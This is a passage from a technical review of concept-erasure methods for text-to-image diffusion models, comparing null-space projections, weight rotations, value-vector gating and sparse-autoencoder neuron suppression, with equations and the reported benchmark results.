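The refinements matter more than the null space itself. Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style and measured the average FID for four other painters. The plain null-space method scored 50.43, worse than the average of 44.46 calculated from their figures for UCE. Fixing the two constant vectors lowered the null-space method's score to 48.17, the filter lowered it to 38.02, and the variants lowered it to 29.35. Guaranteeing that the listed vectors are preserved evidently does not protect images if the list is badly chosen.

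SPEED erased 100 celebrities in 5 seconds, whereas MACE, a fine-tuning method, took about 29 minutes. After SPEED's edit, the detector recognised 5.9% of the erased people and 85.5% of the others, close to the 89.7% for the unedited model. Sun and colleagues point out that the 5 seconds exclude preparing the retained list. The claim that SPEED disturbs every non-target concept least is slightly too strong, because when Li and colleagues erased Picasso, the FID for Monet was 19.87 with SPEED and 16.72 with UCE.

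Protecting the retained concepts can also hinder erasure. Sun and colleagues erased each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of object categories, and had CLIP classify 200 new images of the erased class. After SPEED erased "airplane", CLIP still recognised an airplane in 57.8% of the images. The average over all ten classes was 12.8%, only slightly better than UCE's 13.5%. One possible reason is that the edit has little to act on when the target lies largely within the span of the retained concepts. Li and colleagues defend their weaker scores on cartoon characters by arguing that the target is already gone and that lowering the CLIP score further only damages neighbouring concepts. This argument does not apply to the images in which CLIP still recognised an airplane.

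### A substitute chosen by projection, and bounds on the error

Double Projections uses the same null space but also addresses the choice of substitute, which UCE and SPEED leave to the user. This choice affected the results when Sun and colleagues tested their own method on 100 celebrities. The detector recognised 94.4% of the retained people with "celebrity" as the substitute and 91.6% with the empty prompt.

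Zhang and colleagues collect the text vectors of several safe concepts in a matrix S and project the target onto their span:

c\* = S(SᵀS)⁺Sᵀc

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which works even when some safe vectors are combinations of others. The result is the vector in the safe span closest to the target. A closer substitute requires a smaller change to W, which generally disturbs the model less. But a substitute that is too close can defeat the purpose of erasure. If the safe list includes concepts closely related to the target, their span may contain a vector that still evokes it, even if each concept is harmless by itself.

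The second projection computes the change. Let the columns of U₂ be an orthonormal basis of the directions at right angles to all retained concepts, and let x = U₂ᵀc be the part of the target in those directions. Then

Δ = W(c\* − c)xᵀU₂ᵀ / ‖x‖²

Multiplying Δ by c gives exactly W(c\* − c), so the target's output becomes the substitute's. Δ maps every retained vector to zero (ΔC₀ = 0), so by the preservation theorem, the edited matrix gives the same output as the original for every linear combination of retained vectors.

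The formula also gives the size of the change, ‖W(c\* − c)‖ / ‖x‖, which grows as the target approaches the retained span. With a single retained concept at a cosine of 0.6 to the target, the change is 1.25 times as large as with no overlap, and at a cosine of 0.99 it is about seven times as large. The larger change does not affect the listed concepts, but it may affect unlisted ones.

For long lists, Zhang and colleagues protect only the k strongest directions of C₀ and treat the rest as free. Preservation is then approximate, and for every retained vector p

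‖Δp‖ ≤ ‖Z‖ σ_{k+1}

Here σ_{k+1} is the largest singular value among the unprotected directions, and Z is the change Δ written in terms of those directions, Δ = ZU₂ᵀ. When the singular values fall quickly, protecting a few directions is enough. But ‖Z‖ grows as the target approaches the protected subspace, which loosens the bound for every retained concept.

On the erasure side, a single target still reaches its substitute exactly unless it lies entirely in the protected subspace. For several targets the result is

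ΔC₁ = W(C\* − C₁)VVᵀ

The columns of V form an orthonormal basis of the row space of U₂ᵀC₁, the matrix of the targets' unprotected parts. If these parts are linearly independent, VVᵀ is the identity and the edit maps every target to its substitute. If two targets differ only within the protected subspace, their unprotected parts are identical, so the edit changes each by the average of the two intended changes. Zhang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the size of the change to each target, but a large change in a key or value does not prove that the target is absent from the image.

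Zhang and colleagues tested the method by erasing ten ImageNet categories from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, with an image classifier as judge:

| Average over ten erased objects | Unedited | UCE | Double Projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased object still recognised | 85.9% | 7.8% | 0.8% |
| Loss of accuracy on the other nine | – | 6.7 points | 2.4 points |

Most of the difference in erasure comes from two objects, "golf ball" and "cassette player". Zhang and colleagues traced it to UCE's published code, which edits only the last word of a phrase, so "golf ball" became "golf sphere" and the model kept drawing golf balls. Without these two objects, the erasure averages are 1.3% and 0.8%. The advantage in preservation remains, with losses of 5.0 and 1.9 points. These tests do not show whether the first projection helps, because Zhang and colleagues gave each object a single fixed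 substitute, such as "temple" for "church", chosen with ChatGPT's help.

The theorem guarantees no loss for retained concepts, yet the method lost an average of 2.4 points on them. The theorem applies to the vectors in C₀, but the text encoder does not produce those exact vectors for real prompts. It adds information about a word's position and the words around it, so "church" in "an image of a church" has a slightly different vector from "church" in the list. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues edited a newer model, FLUX, at its embedding layer, where information from different words has not yet mixed. The average loss there was 0.6 points. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ, but the explanation is plausible and applies equally to UCE and SPEED.

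*HOSE* (2026) also keeps weight changes orthogonal to a subspace of general knowledge. It adds a different limit on the size of the change in each layer of the denoiser, on the grounds that the layers have different functions and a uniform edit does not account for this.

### Rotating a layer instead of adding to it

Sun and colleagues blame the side effects of the earlier methods on the addition itself. Adding Δ to W changes the lengths of its columns, their directions and the angles between them all at once. Their method, Orthogonal Concept Erasure, multiplies instead:

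W′ = QW,  with QᵀQ = I

Q rotates all columns of W together and may also reflect them, so their lengths and the angles between them stay the same. Sun and colleagues call the columns "neurons". Each column contains the weights that multiply one of the 768 numbers in the text vector. "Neuron" more often refers to a unit that computes one output, which would be a row of W. The SAE neurons in OrthoEraser are different from both.

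To justify the rotation, they changed the key and value matrices in three ways and generated images of a cat. Halving the length of every column left the cat in the images. Rotating each column separately substantially reduced image quality. Applying one small rotation to all columns made the images clearly drift away from a cat. They concluded that a concept's meaning depends on the direction of the columns and hardly on their length, and that image quality depends on the angles between columns.

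This is thin evidence, consisting of example pictures for one concept with no measurements, and it supports a narrower conclusion. The matrix's output for a text vector c is the sum of the columns weighted by the numbers in c:

Wc = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c₇₆₈w₇₆₈

Halving only one column would change the direction of this sum, but halving every column changes only its length. The experiment therefore tested the only kind of change in column length that cannot alter the direction of any output, and the relative lengths of the columns may matter a great deal.

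Direction matters only in relation to the rest of the network. Cross-attention compares a query q with a key k through their dot product, which stays the same when both undergo the same rotation Q, since (Qq)ᵀ(Qk) = qᵀk. The cat experiment rotated only the keys and values, so they no longer matched the unchanged queries and the unchanged layers that use the values. This mismatch should affect other concepts too, but the experiment covers only the cat.

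The method itself doesn't depend on this argument. For one target, Sun and colleagues look for the rotation that minimises

‖QWC₁ − WC\*‖² + ‖QWC₀ − WC₀‖²

This is UCE's objective with a rotation in place of an addition. It is an orthogonal Procrustes problem, and its exact solution is Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of M = W(C\*C₁ᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ)Wᵀ.

A rotation exactly preserves the length of every output and the angle between any two. It can therefore move Snoopy's output exactly onto the dog's and leave every retained output in place only if those two outputs already have the same length and the same dot product with each retained output. That will almost never be the case, so a rotation, like UCE, preserves individual retained concepts only approximately.

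With many targets the demands conflict, and Sun and colleagues relax the goal. Each erased person no longer has to land on a particular substitute. It is enough that the subspace of all targets turns away from everything at right angles to the substitutes. Let R be the projector onto the span of the targets' outputs and R\* the projector onto the span of the substitutes' outputs. The matrix to decompose is then

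M = −λₑ(I − R\*)R + W(λ₀K₀ + λᵣCₙCₙᵀ)Wᵀ

The first term erases the target concepts. K₀ is the average of ccᵀ over the tokens of 30,000 everyday captions. It takes about 3 seconds to compute and can be reused for every later erasure. The columns of Cₙ are related concepts that need special protection, such as other celebrities. For the erasure of 100 celebrities, the three weights were 900, 50 and 3.

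With these settings the method took 4.3 seconds. The detector recognised 3.4% of the erased people and 94.4% of the others, compared with 5.2% and 92.7% for SPEED. The advantage over SPEED was much clearer on CIFAR-10, where an average of 2.7% of images still showed the erased class, compared with 12.8% for SPEED. The 100 "other" celebrities were the same people as on the protected list, so their score is weak evidence of how well the method preserves people who were not listed. There is still a trade-off between erasure and preservation, as raising λₑ from 900 to 1,200 lowered recognition of the erased people to 2.0% but also lowered that of the others to 89.7%.

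It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the rotation. Sun and colleagues also tried the rotation with the original goal, in which every target must land on its own substitute. The detector then recognised 7.6% of the erased people and 91.4% of the others. This result is far better than UCE's in the same test but worse than that of SPEED, which adds a change to the weights. The method's lead over SPEED therefore comes from the relaxed goal. Sun and colleagues did not test Double Projections, and Zhang and colleagues did not test SPEED, so all three methods cannot be ranked from either set of experiments.

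In the final experiments, Sun and colleagues rotated only the key matrices. The values of an erased concept, which determine what it contributes to the picture, therefore remain unchanged in the model file.

### Removing directions without a substitute

CURE (Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025) removes the target without naming a replacement. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes it as follows. CURE computes the main directions spanned by the text vectors of prompts about the target. It reweights these directions by strength, with a weight that levels off for the strongest ones, and projects the resulting subspace out of the cross-attention matrices. It also takes a retained subspace into account.

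Sun and colleagues instead class CURE with the methods that intervene while the model is running. For the denoiser's input the two descriptions come to the same thing. If F is the matrix that extracts the unwanted part of a text vector, then

[W(I − F)]c = W[(I − F)c]

The left side edits the weights, and the right side edits the text vector just before it reaches them. Both produce the same keys and values, but only the left side stores the edit in the model file.

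Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, present a method called CARE that does not change the weights at all. It belongs in this comparison because it faces the same problem as UCE, one step further along: it edits the value vectors that W_V has just produced. CARE builds on AdaVD, a method from 2025 that records the value vector t of the target and removes the part of each prompt's value vector v along it:

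v′ = v − g · (t·v / t·t) t

The factor g is a gate that is close to zero when v and t point in different directions and rises smoothly as they align, so most unrelated words pass through nearly unchanged. However, t also contains features the target shares with its neighbours. The value vector for Snoopy includes features of cartoon characters in general, so removing all of t also damages the model's images of Mickey Mouse.

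CARE therefore corrects the direction before projecting. Upman and colleagues record the value vectors of a few retained concepts, put them in the rows of a matrix B with m rows, and compute

d = (BᵀB/m + γI)⁻¹ t

The inverse shrinks the parts of t that lie in directions the retained concepts use heavily. CARE then removes the part of v along d, rather than the part along t. It uses d to set both the amount and the direction of the subtraction, whereas LEACE uses its corrected direction only to set the amount.

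The number γ sets the balance between erasing and preserving, as the earlier two-dimensional example shows. Take t = (1, 0), one retained concept at (0.6, 0.8), and a fully open gate:

| Setting | Target's own reading removed | Retained concept's own reading lost |
|---|---|---|
| Very large γ (same as AdaVD) | 100% | 36% |
| γ = 0.5 | 85% | 6% |
| γ close to zero | 64% | 0% |

In the last row, CARE removes only the part of the target outside the retained subspace. It leaves the part inside that subspace, because removing it would also change the retained concept.

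When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy, CARE removed the character more fully than AdaVD and changed Mickey Mouse less. Snoopy's CLIP score was 19.42 with CARE and 20.28 with AdaVD, while Mickey's FID was 4.43 with CARE and 5.72 with AdaVD. When they erased both characters together, CARE left a good deal more of Mickey, whose CLIP score was 22.55, compared with 19.93 for AdaVD and 26.57 for the original model. CARE still changed the concepts that were meant to stay less than AdaVD did. Upman and colleagues took the competing methods' scores from AdaVD's evaluation, so small differences may reflect the set-up.

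The gap between these gated edits and the edits to the weights is larger. After Snoopy's removal, Mickey's FID was 23.41 with SPEED and 24.87 with UCE in Li and colleagues' test, about five times CARE's value. FIDs from different teams are not strictly comparable, and these two teams used different numbers of denoising steps. But CA, a fine-tuning method that both teams tested, scored 37.08 in one table and 38.44 in the other, so the set-ups cannot differ enough to explain the gap. The gate probably explains it, because a changed matrix acts on every word of every prompt, while CARE acts mostly on words that resemble the target. However, anyone with a copy of the model can switch CARE off.

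The methods differ in what they project and in what they keep exactly:

| Method | What it projects or changes | Onto what | Kept exactly | Kept approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE, RECE | Adds a least-squares change to W; no projection | – | Nothing in general | Outputs for retained concepts |
| SPEED | The change in W | Null space of the filtered retained concepts | Outputs for those concepts, the opening marker and the empty prompt | Concepts that the filter dropped, and all unlisted ones |
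| Double Projections | The target's text vector; then the change in W | Span of safe concepts; then null space of the retained concepts | Outputs for the listed vectors, if no direction is dropped | The same words in real prompts; all retained concepts if directions are dropped |
| Orthogonal Concept Erasure | Rotates the key matrix; projectors only define the goal | – | Lengths of keys and angles between them; all values | The key of each retained concept |
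| CURE | The cross-attention matrices | Directions outside the target's subspace | Outputs for text vectors at right angles to that subspace | Everything that overlaps with it |
| CARE | Value vectors at run time | Directions at right angles to the corrected target direction | All weights; retained values only as γ approaches zero | Retained values at ordinary settings |

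## Finding the neurons that carry a concept

UCE, SPEED and Double Projections start from the whole text vector of a word such as "Snoopy", including what it shares with other cartoon characters. Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into many smaller components, then searches for the ones that occur only with the target.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

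A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation h they compute

Z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

h′ = W_dec Z + b_pre

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, a long list of learned vectors. The encoder estimates how much of each vector is in h, and the decoder adds up the vectors in those amounts to get the reconstruction h′. The vector b_pre centres the activations, and b_enc is a learned offset for each dictionary entry. Erasure papers call each entry a neuron, although it is not a unit of the image model. An SAE neuron fires when its amount in Z is above zero.

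Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h′ − h‖² and uses no concept labels. With more entries than dimensions, the network could reconstruct almost anything by mixing all its entries, and no single entry would need to mean anything. Each reconstruction is therefore limited to a few entries. Some autoencoders add a penalty on the sum of all amounts, but this also shrinks the amounts that the reconstruction needs. The Top-K rule avoids this by keeping the K largest amounts and setting the others to zero. A small extra loss term trains entries that have not fired for a long time, so that they do not stay unused.

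In the earlier two-dimensional example, an encoder with the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) would return the true amounts, 2 units of the target and 3 of the harmless concept, so an edit could remove the target without changing the harmless concept. With thousands of entries in 768 dimensions, no set of rows can return the exact amount for every entry, but the ReLU and the Top-K rule can remove many of the resulting small false readings. The amounts are still estimates, and h′ never matches h exactly.

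### Suppressing one neuron

*A Single Neuron Works*, by He and colleagues, presents Single Neuron-based Concept Erasure (SNCE). Its autoencoder has 3,072 entries, four for each dimension of the text encoder's ninth block, and K = 32, so about 1% of the entries can fire at once. He and colleagues trained it on 30,000 prompts from I2P and DiffusionDB, a collection of users' prompts, using only the DiffusionDB prompts that a classifier rated as probably unsafe. An autoencoder trained on such text is likely to devote entries to nudity, whereas one trained on ordinary captions might not have a suitable neuron.

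To find the neurons for a concept, He and colleagues had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, write 100 pairs of prompts meant to differ only in that concept. One pair is "A photo of a naked woman, hyperrealistic 8k" and the same prompt without "naked". The pairs define what the method will erase, and they do not always match the concept's name. The published examples for violence are all about blood, including "a still life of bloody bandages and medical supplies", so the neuron selected with them may be one for blood. Some pairs for guns differ in more than the gun. In one, a sniper rifle with a steaming barrel becomes a camera with a steaming lens.

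The next step is to score the neurons. He and colleagues scale the activations to unit length, count the token positions f_i at which neuron i fires, and multiply this count by the neuron's mean activation over all N positions:

s_i = f_i × (1/N) Σ_j Z_ij

The mean already depends on how often the neuron fires, so the score counts frequency twice. A neuron with an activation of 0.1 at each of 20 positions therefore scores higher (40/N) than one with an activation of 0.3 at each of 10 positions (30/N).

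They then discard every neuron that also fires for the neutral prompts, which leave out the concept. Neurons 1191 and 2187, for example, fired for both prompts in the pairs, so they probably represent something general such as "photo" or "woman". Of the remaining neurons, 2755 had the highest score for nudity. The result depends on what the neutral prompts contain. "A photo of a woman" does not mention bare skin, so a neuron that also fires for swimwear could be kept.

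Finally, they subtract the chosen neurons' dictionary vectors from the activation. For a single neuron with dictionary vector d, the edit is

h_m(t) = h(t) − λ Z_c d

where t is the user's prompt, λ is the edit strength (0.8 for nudity), and Z_c is the neuron's activation on a fixed list of words: "naked, nude, bare, exposed, stripped, topless, male genitalia, penis, buttocks".

The results on I2P, with detections grouped by how revealing the body part is, were as follows:

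| Neurons suppressed | None | 1 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All detected body parts | 646 | 25 | 23 | 17 |
| Breasts, genitalia, buttocks | 304 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Feet, bellies, armpits | 342 | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| FID against the original model | – | 15.85 | 16.53 | 16.64 |

(For ten neurons, the published counts for the separate parts add up to 24 instead of 23.) Using twenty neurons instead of one lowers the total by eight, but the whole reduction comes from feet, bellies and armpits. The count of more revealing parts barely changes, so on these prompts a single neuron achieves nearly all the useful reduction. Using twenty also changes the images of everyday scenes slightly more.

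### A fixed shift

The subtracted term λZ_c d does not depend on the prompt t, so by its published equations, SNCE subtracts the same vector from "a naked woman" and "a bowl of fruit". The autoencoder helps to choose the direction and sets the amount once, but it does not estimate how much nudity the current prompt contains, so SNCE loses the advantage shown in the two-dimensional example. If a prompt contains more of the neuron's vector than the scaled amount from the word list, some of it remains. If the prompt contains less, the edit pushes the activation below zero along that vector, a value that the autoencoder can never produce.

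SNCE shifts h by a constant instead of replacing it with the imperfect reconstruction h′, so it avoids reconstruction error. The shift also works when an unusual prompt fails to make the chosen neuron fire. It appears to do little harm to everyday scenes, since SNCE's FID of 15.85 is the lowest in He and colleagues' comparison, so the model's later layers seem to tolerate it. However, with ten or twenty neurons, other parts of the images changed noticeably once λ exceeded 1.0.

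Since the amount is fixed, λ has to be large enough for the most explicit prompts. The share of I2P nudity prompts that still produced a detected nude was 4.29% at λ = 0.6, 1.50% at 1.0 and 1.28% at 1.2. Higher values therefore removed nudity more effectively in these measurements by He and colleagues, although they write at one point that lower values do.

The experiment is good evidence that subtracting one well-chosen vector removes most nudity from images generated from ordinary prompts, but weaker evidence that the concept resides in one neuron. The difference of means between the 100 prompt pairs also yields a single vector, without an autoencoder. If subtracting that vector worked equally well, little of the success could be attributed to the neuron, but He and colleagues compare SNCE only with other published erasure methods, not with this simpler edit. On the adversarial prompts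 from P4D, 42.6% of attempts still produced nudity, so subtracting one neuron's vector does not cancel everything that can evoke the concept.

*SAE Debias*, a method for reducing gender stereotypes in images of professions, shows how close a vector built from sparse autoencoder neurons can be to an ordinary difference of means. In *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) average the sparse activations of men's and women's biographies within each profession, subtract one average from the other, and pass the result through the decoder. Every neuron whose average differs contributes to the resulting vector. Because the decoder is linear, this vector is the difference between the average reconstructions. If the reconstructions are accurate, it is nearly the difference of means in the text encoder.

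### Neurons elsewhere in the model

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) places two autoencoders inside the denoiser, one after a cross-attention block for objects and the other after a different cross-attention block for styles. Each block outputs a 16×16 grid with 1,280 numbers at every location, and the autoencoder treats each location as a separate example. Each autoencoder covers all denoising steps. Cywiński and Deja trained both on images from 81,600 prompts, which combine simple sentences about 20 objects with 50 styles.

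Their score compares shares of activation. With μ_i as the average activation of neuron i at a given denoising step,

score(i) = μ_i(target) / Σ_j μ_j(target) − μ_i(other) / Σ_j μ_j(other)

A chosen neuron may therefore also fire for other concepts, as long as it accounts for a larger share of the activation when the target is present. On average, about 1.9 neurons per object passed the threshold. During generation, SAeUron multiplies a chosen neuron's activation by a negative number, which reverses its contribution instead of deleting it. It does this only where the neuron fires above its average, so unlike SNCE's shift, the edit depends on the image. The neurons for "butterfly", for example, fired on the parts of the image that showed the butterfly. SAeUron also adds back the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so locations without an active target neuron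 stay unchanged.

Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 objects that comes with a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and classifiers. After SAeUron erased a style, the classifier failed to find it in 96.8% of images and still recognised the other styles in 98.7%. Objects were harder to erase, and the classifier failed to find the erased object in 84.2% of images. It recognised the other objects in 90.1% but the correct style in only 76.8%. SAeUron makes generation about 10% slower, whereas SNCE edits the text vectors once, before denoising starts.

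Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, also work in the text encoder, but they edit only prompts that a test classifies as containing a target concept. For each target, they list the most active neurons and remove from the list any that are also listed for a concept they want to keep. The list for "nudity", for example, loses the neurons for the human body that it shares with "person". They then scale down the remaining neurons and decode the result. Because decoding introduces reconstruction error even for harmless text, they use the edited version only if this error is below a threshold, which they take as a sign of the target, and otherwise keep the original. This test works only if the autoencoder reconstructs target text better than other text. In their experiment, the errors for 50 target celebrities were clearly separate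 from those for 100 other celebrities, 100 artistic styles and everyday captions. Prompts correctly classified as harmless remain exactly unchanged, which SNCE cannot offer, but target prompts that the test misses also go through unedited.

The "neurons" in Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2025), *ConceptPrune*, are individual weights in the denoiser's feed-forward layers, which process each image location separately after cross-attention. The method uses no autoencoder. Chavhan and colleagues run the model on target prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and neutral prompts such as "a cat", and score every weight by its absolute value times the size of the activation it multiplies. They select a weight if its score for the target prompts is near the top of its row and higher than its score for the neutral prompts. Because the weight's own value is the same in both scores, the second condition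 only checks whether its input is larger when the target is present. They collect these weights over the first denoising steps, usually ten, and set them to zero.

Removing about 0.12% of the model's weights with ConceptPrune reduced the number of I2P prompts that produced nudity from 796 to 47. These figures count prompts, while the 646 and 25 in SNCE's test count body parts, so they do not show which method erases more. In a denoiser with roughly 860 million weights, 0.12% is about a million weights. The finding suggests that a concept depends on a limited part of the network, but one larger than a single neuron. Unlike the edits with autoencoders, ConceptPrune stores its change in the model file.

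### Whether one neuron is one concept

Erasing a concept by suppressing a single neuron relies on two assumptions. The first is that the concept occupies only that neuron, so suppressing it is enough. The second is that the neuron represents nothing else, so suppressing it leaves other concepts intact. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations from a few active neurons guarantees neither. It can spread a concept over several neurons (feature splitting) or use one neuron for features that often occur together.

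Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out when a single neuron could identify a concept at all. They treat a concept as a set C of activations and call all the others D. A neuron with an ordinary ReLU fires on one side of a flat boundary. It can therefore fire for all of C and nothing in D only if such a boundary separates the two:

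Conv(C) ∩ closure(Conv(D)) = ∅

Conv(C) is the convex hull of C, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains C, and the closure adds the region's edge. A concept surrounded by others fails this condition, but several neurons may still identify it jointly. Each can exclude a different group of neighbours, so that only the target makes all of them fire. This requires only that the hull of C contain none of the other activations and no points that they come arbitrarily close to. If harmless examples lie within the target's hull, no combination of this kind works, however large the dictionary.

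Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured how well neurons matched concepts with F1, a score that reaches 1 only if a neuron fires for every example of the concept and for nothing else. For a concept surrounded by other data points in an artificial two-dimensional dataset, the score rose from 0.405 with one ReLU neuron to 0.887 with seven. They then tested 15 real concepts: ten classes of photographs and five levels of star rating for reviews. With ReLU autoencoders, 13 of the 15 reached their best score with several neurons. But when the comparison included Top-K autoencoders, a single Top-K neuron scored highest for 12 of the 15.

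This supports SNCE's use of a Top-K autoencoder to choose a neuron, but the neuron's selectivity does not carry over to the edit. A Top-K neuron can be more selective than a ReLU neuron because it fires only if its reading is among the K largest, so competing neurons add boundaries to the region in which it fires, and that region can have a complicated shape. SNCE's edit, however, moves every activation along one straight direction, whether or not the neuron would have fired. A neuron can therefore detect nudity very well while its dictionary vector also affects other concepts.

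In a large network, even detection by one neuron is unreliable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues examined 36 autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B and looked for neurons that represent the first letter of a token. For each letter, they took the most specific neuron that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. The tokens the neuron fired on approximately matched those beginning with the letter in only 5% of cases. A neuron for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to represent something like "a b near the start". First letters are an odd concept for a network to represent, and nudity may well be more natural. Still, the mismatch would have been easy to overlook, because a simple description of the "b" neuron scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

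The same experiments show feature absorption, a problem that matters more for erasure. One neuron for the letter "s" did not fire on 682 tokens that begin with "s", and in 306 of these cases a narrower neuron for the fragment "st" fired instead. An image model's neuron for "naked" could likewise fail to fire on "topless" because a more specific neuron fires instead. SAeUron would then leave the activation unchanged, since it acts only where a chosen neuron fires. SNCE would still subtract the "naked" neuron's vector, but this would remove only what the two neurons' vectors have in common.

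### Training the autoencoder to separate concepts

Concepts do not naturally have one neuron each, so *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) uses labels to train an autoencoder to assign one to each concept. It starts from an ordinary autoencoder, uses SAeUron's score to find the best neuron for each concept, and continues training with an extra loss that is low when this neuron fires strongly for its concept. Erasure then needs only one neuron per concept. The paper reports a score for objects on UnlearnCanvas 9.22% better than SAeUron's and 96.67% less searching for suitable settings. The extra loss encourages the assigned neuron to fire when its concept is present but does not penalise it for firing at other times. A further term discourages correlations between groups, such as objects and styles, but not between two objects. The neuron therefore represents its concept more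 completely but may still fire for other concepts.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*. They erased combinations such as "dogs in cartoon style", which should leave cartoon flowers and dogs in other styles intact. Their method, SAEParate, lets a concept use several neurons rather than one. It trains the autoencoder so that the overall pattern of activations is similar for images of the same concept and different for images of different concepts.

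| Method | Combination erased | Same style, other object kept | Same object, other style kept | Unrelated combinations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% |
| SAEmnesia | 81.0% | 59.6% | 11.2% | 54.6% |
| SAEParate | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 98.8% |

The three methods averaged between 94.0% and 97.1% when the target was a single style or object. With combinations, SAeUron removed most of the style along with the target, and SAEmnesia removed most of the object. Cassano and colleagues did not design SAEmnesia for combinations, and Kim and colleagues adapted it themselves, so its figures may understate its ability. SAEParate was also trained with labels for style–object combinations, so its lead would probably be smaller for a concept that nobody labelled in advance.

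The experiments nevertheless locate the cause of the damage fairly well. The neurons selected for different objects overlapped in ordinary autoencoders but not at all in SAEParate's. Separating them required both the new training objective and an additional nonlinear layer in the encoder. In an ablation on objects, the ordinary autoencoder averaged 84.1%. The objective alone raised the average score to 90.2%, the layer alone lowered it to 80.6%, and both together raised it to 95.2%. This fits the geometric result that a flat boundary often cannot isolate a concept.

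Subtracting one neuron's dictionary vector during an edit can also change the values the encoder computes for other neurons with overlapping vectors, even if the neurons never fire for the same prompt. SNCE and SAeUron select neurons by when they fire and do not measure this side effect. OrthoEraser measures it and calls the harmless neurons whose values shift most "coupled neurons".

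## Coupled neurons and the projected edit, step by step

Like SNCE, OrthoEraser works inside the text encoder while the model runs, but it edits the activation differently. Shi and colleagues first find the neurons coupled to the target, which for nudity might include neurons for skin or swimwear. They then project the edit so that it no longer moves the activation along those neurons' dictionary vectors. This method can't protect every harmless neuron, because the vectors of a dictionary with thousands of entries normally span the whole space, and only a zero edit is orthogonal to all of them.

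### Choosing the layer and the neurons

In a text encoder, attention determines how much each token position takes from the others. Shi and colleagues score each layer by how strongly its attention diverges when a prompt is sensitive, and they edit only the layer with the highest score. The ninth layer, where SNCE intervenes, scored almost as high. A high score means that the layer processes sensitive prompts differently, but the target and the harmless features may still be hard to separate there. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that some biases and artistic styles may extend over several layers, so editing one might not be enough.

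The chosen layer needs a Top-K sparse autoencoder. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) defines the encoder of such a network as

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre))

Each neuron i has a row e_i in W_enc and a dictionary vector w_i in the decoder. The neuron's value before the Top-K selection is the dot product of e_i with the centred activation. e_i and w_i are learned separately, so they can point in different directions.

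To find the sensitive neurons, Shi and colleagues score each neuron by how often it fires times its mean activation, as in SNCE. They compute this score s_i once for prompts with the target and once for neutral prompts, and rank the neurons by the difference:

score(i) = s_i(target) − s_i(neutral)

He and colleagues had discarded every neuron that fired for the neutral prompts. Ranking by the difference is more lenient. A neuron that scores 40 for the target prompts and 25 for the neutral ones ranks above one that scores 12 and 0, although the first evidently also represents something in the neutral prompts. *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a later erasure method with a rule between these two in strictness. A neuron's score must exceed a high percentile for the target prompts and must not exceed the same percentile for the neutral ones.

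For a given activation h, the sensitive neurons together contribute

d_raw = Σ z_i w_i

where the sum runs over the sensitive neurons. Subtracting d_raw would be plain suppression. Shi and colleagues first use this subtraction as a test. They remove d_raw from h, encode the result again, and record how far the activation of every other neuron has shifted. The neurons with the largest average shift over the prompts become the coupled neurons. Their number is fixed in advance, although, as Shi and colleagues note, a detailed scene involves more harmless features than a simple portrait. They suggest adjusting the number to each prompt in future work.

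### The projected edit

The dictionary vectors of the coupled neurons form the columns of a matrix W_C. They usually overlap, so they cannot serve directly as an orthonormal basis. A QR decomposition, W_C = QR, turns them into one. It scales the first vector to length one, subtracts from the second whatever lies along the first, scales the remainder to length one, and continues in this way. The columns of Q span the same space as the original vectors, and R records how to rebuild those vectors from Q. That span is the protected subspace, and the edit is

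d\* = (I − QQᵀ)d_raw

h̃ = h − λd\*

Because d\* is orthogonal to every column of W_C, the edit does not change the projection onto any coupled neuron's dictionary vector, whatever the edit strength λ.

Shi and colleagues call this "gradient orthogonalization", but the method computes no gradient. It has no loss function and sends nothing backwards through the network. The vector that it projects is a weighted sum of dictionary vectors. The only derivative appears in the proof, where Shi and colleagues ask which permitted edit is closest to plain suppression:

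minimise ½‖d − d_raw‖²  subject to  W_Cᵀd = 0

The answer follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Split d_raw into d\* and the protected part p = QQᵀd_raw. For any permitted d, the vector d − d\* is at right angles to the protected subspace, while p lies inside it. Therefore

‖d − d_raw‖² = ‖d − d\*‖² + ‖p‖²

The last term is the same for every d, so the minimum is at d = d\*. Shi and colleagues obtain the same result with Lagrange multipliers, which give it in the form

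d\* = d_raw − W_C(W_CᵀW_C)⁻¹W_Cᵀd_raw

Replacing W_C with QR reduces the matrix in front of the last d_raw to QQᵀ.

The proof establishes that d\* is the best approximation to plain suppression under the constraint. It doesn't establish how much of the target remains, and it covers only λ = 1. For other strengths, the squared distance between λd\* and d_raw is ‖d_raw‖² − λ(2 − λ)‖d\*‖², so beyond λ = 2 the edit is further from plain suppression than no edit. Shi and colleagues use λ = 3, so the proof justifies the direction of their edit but not its size.

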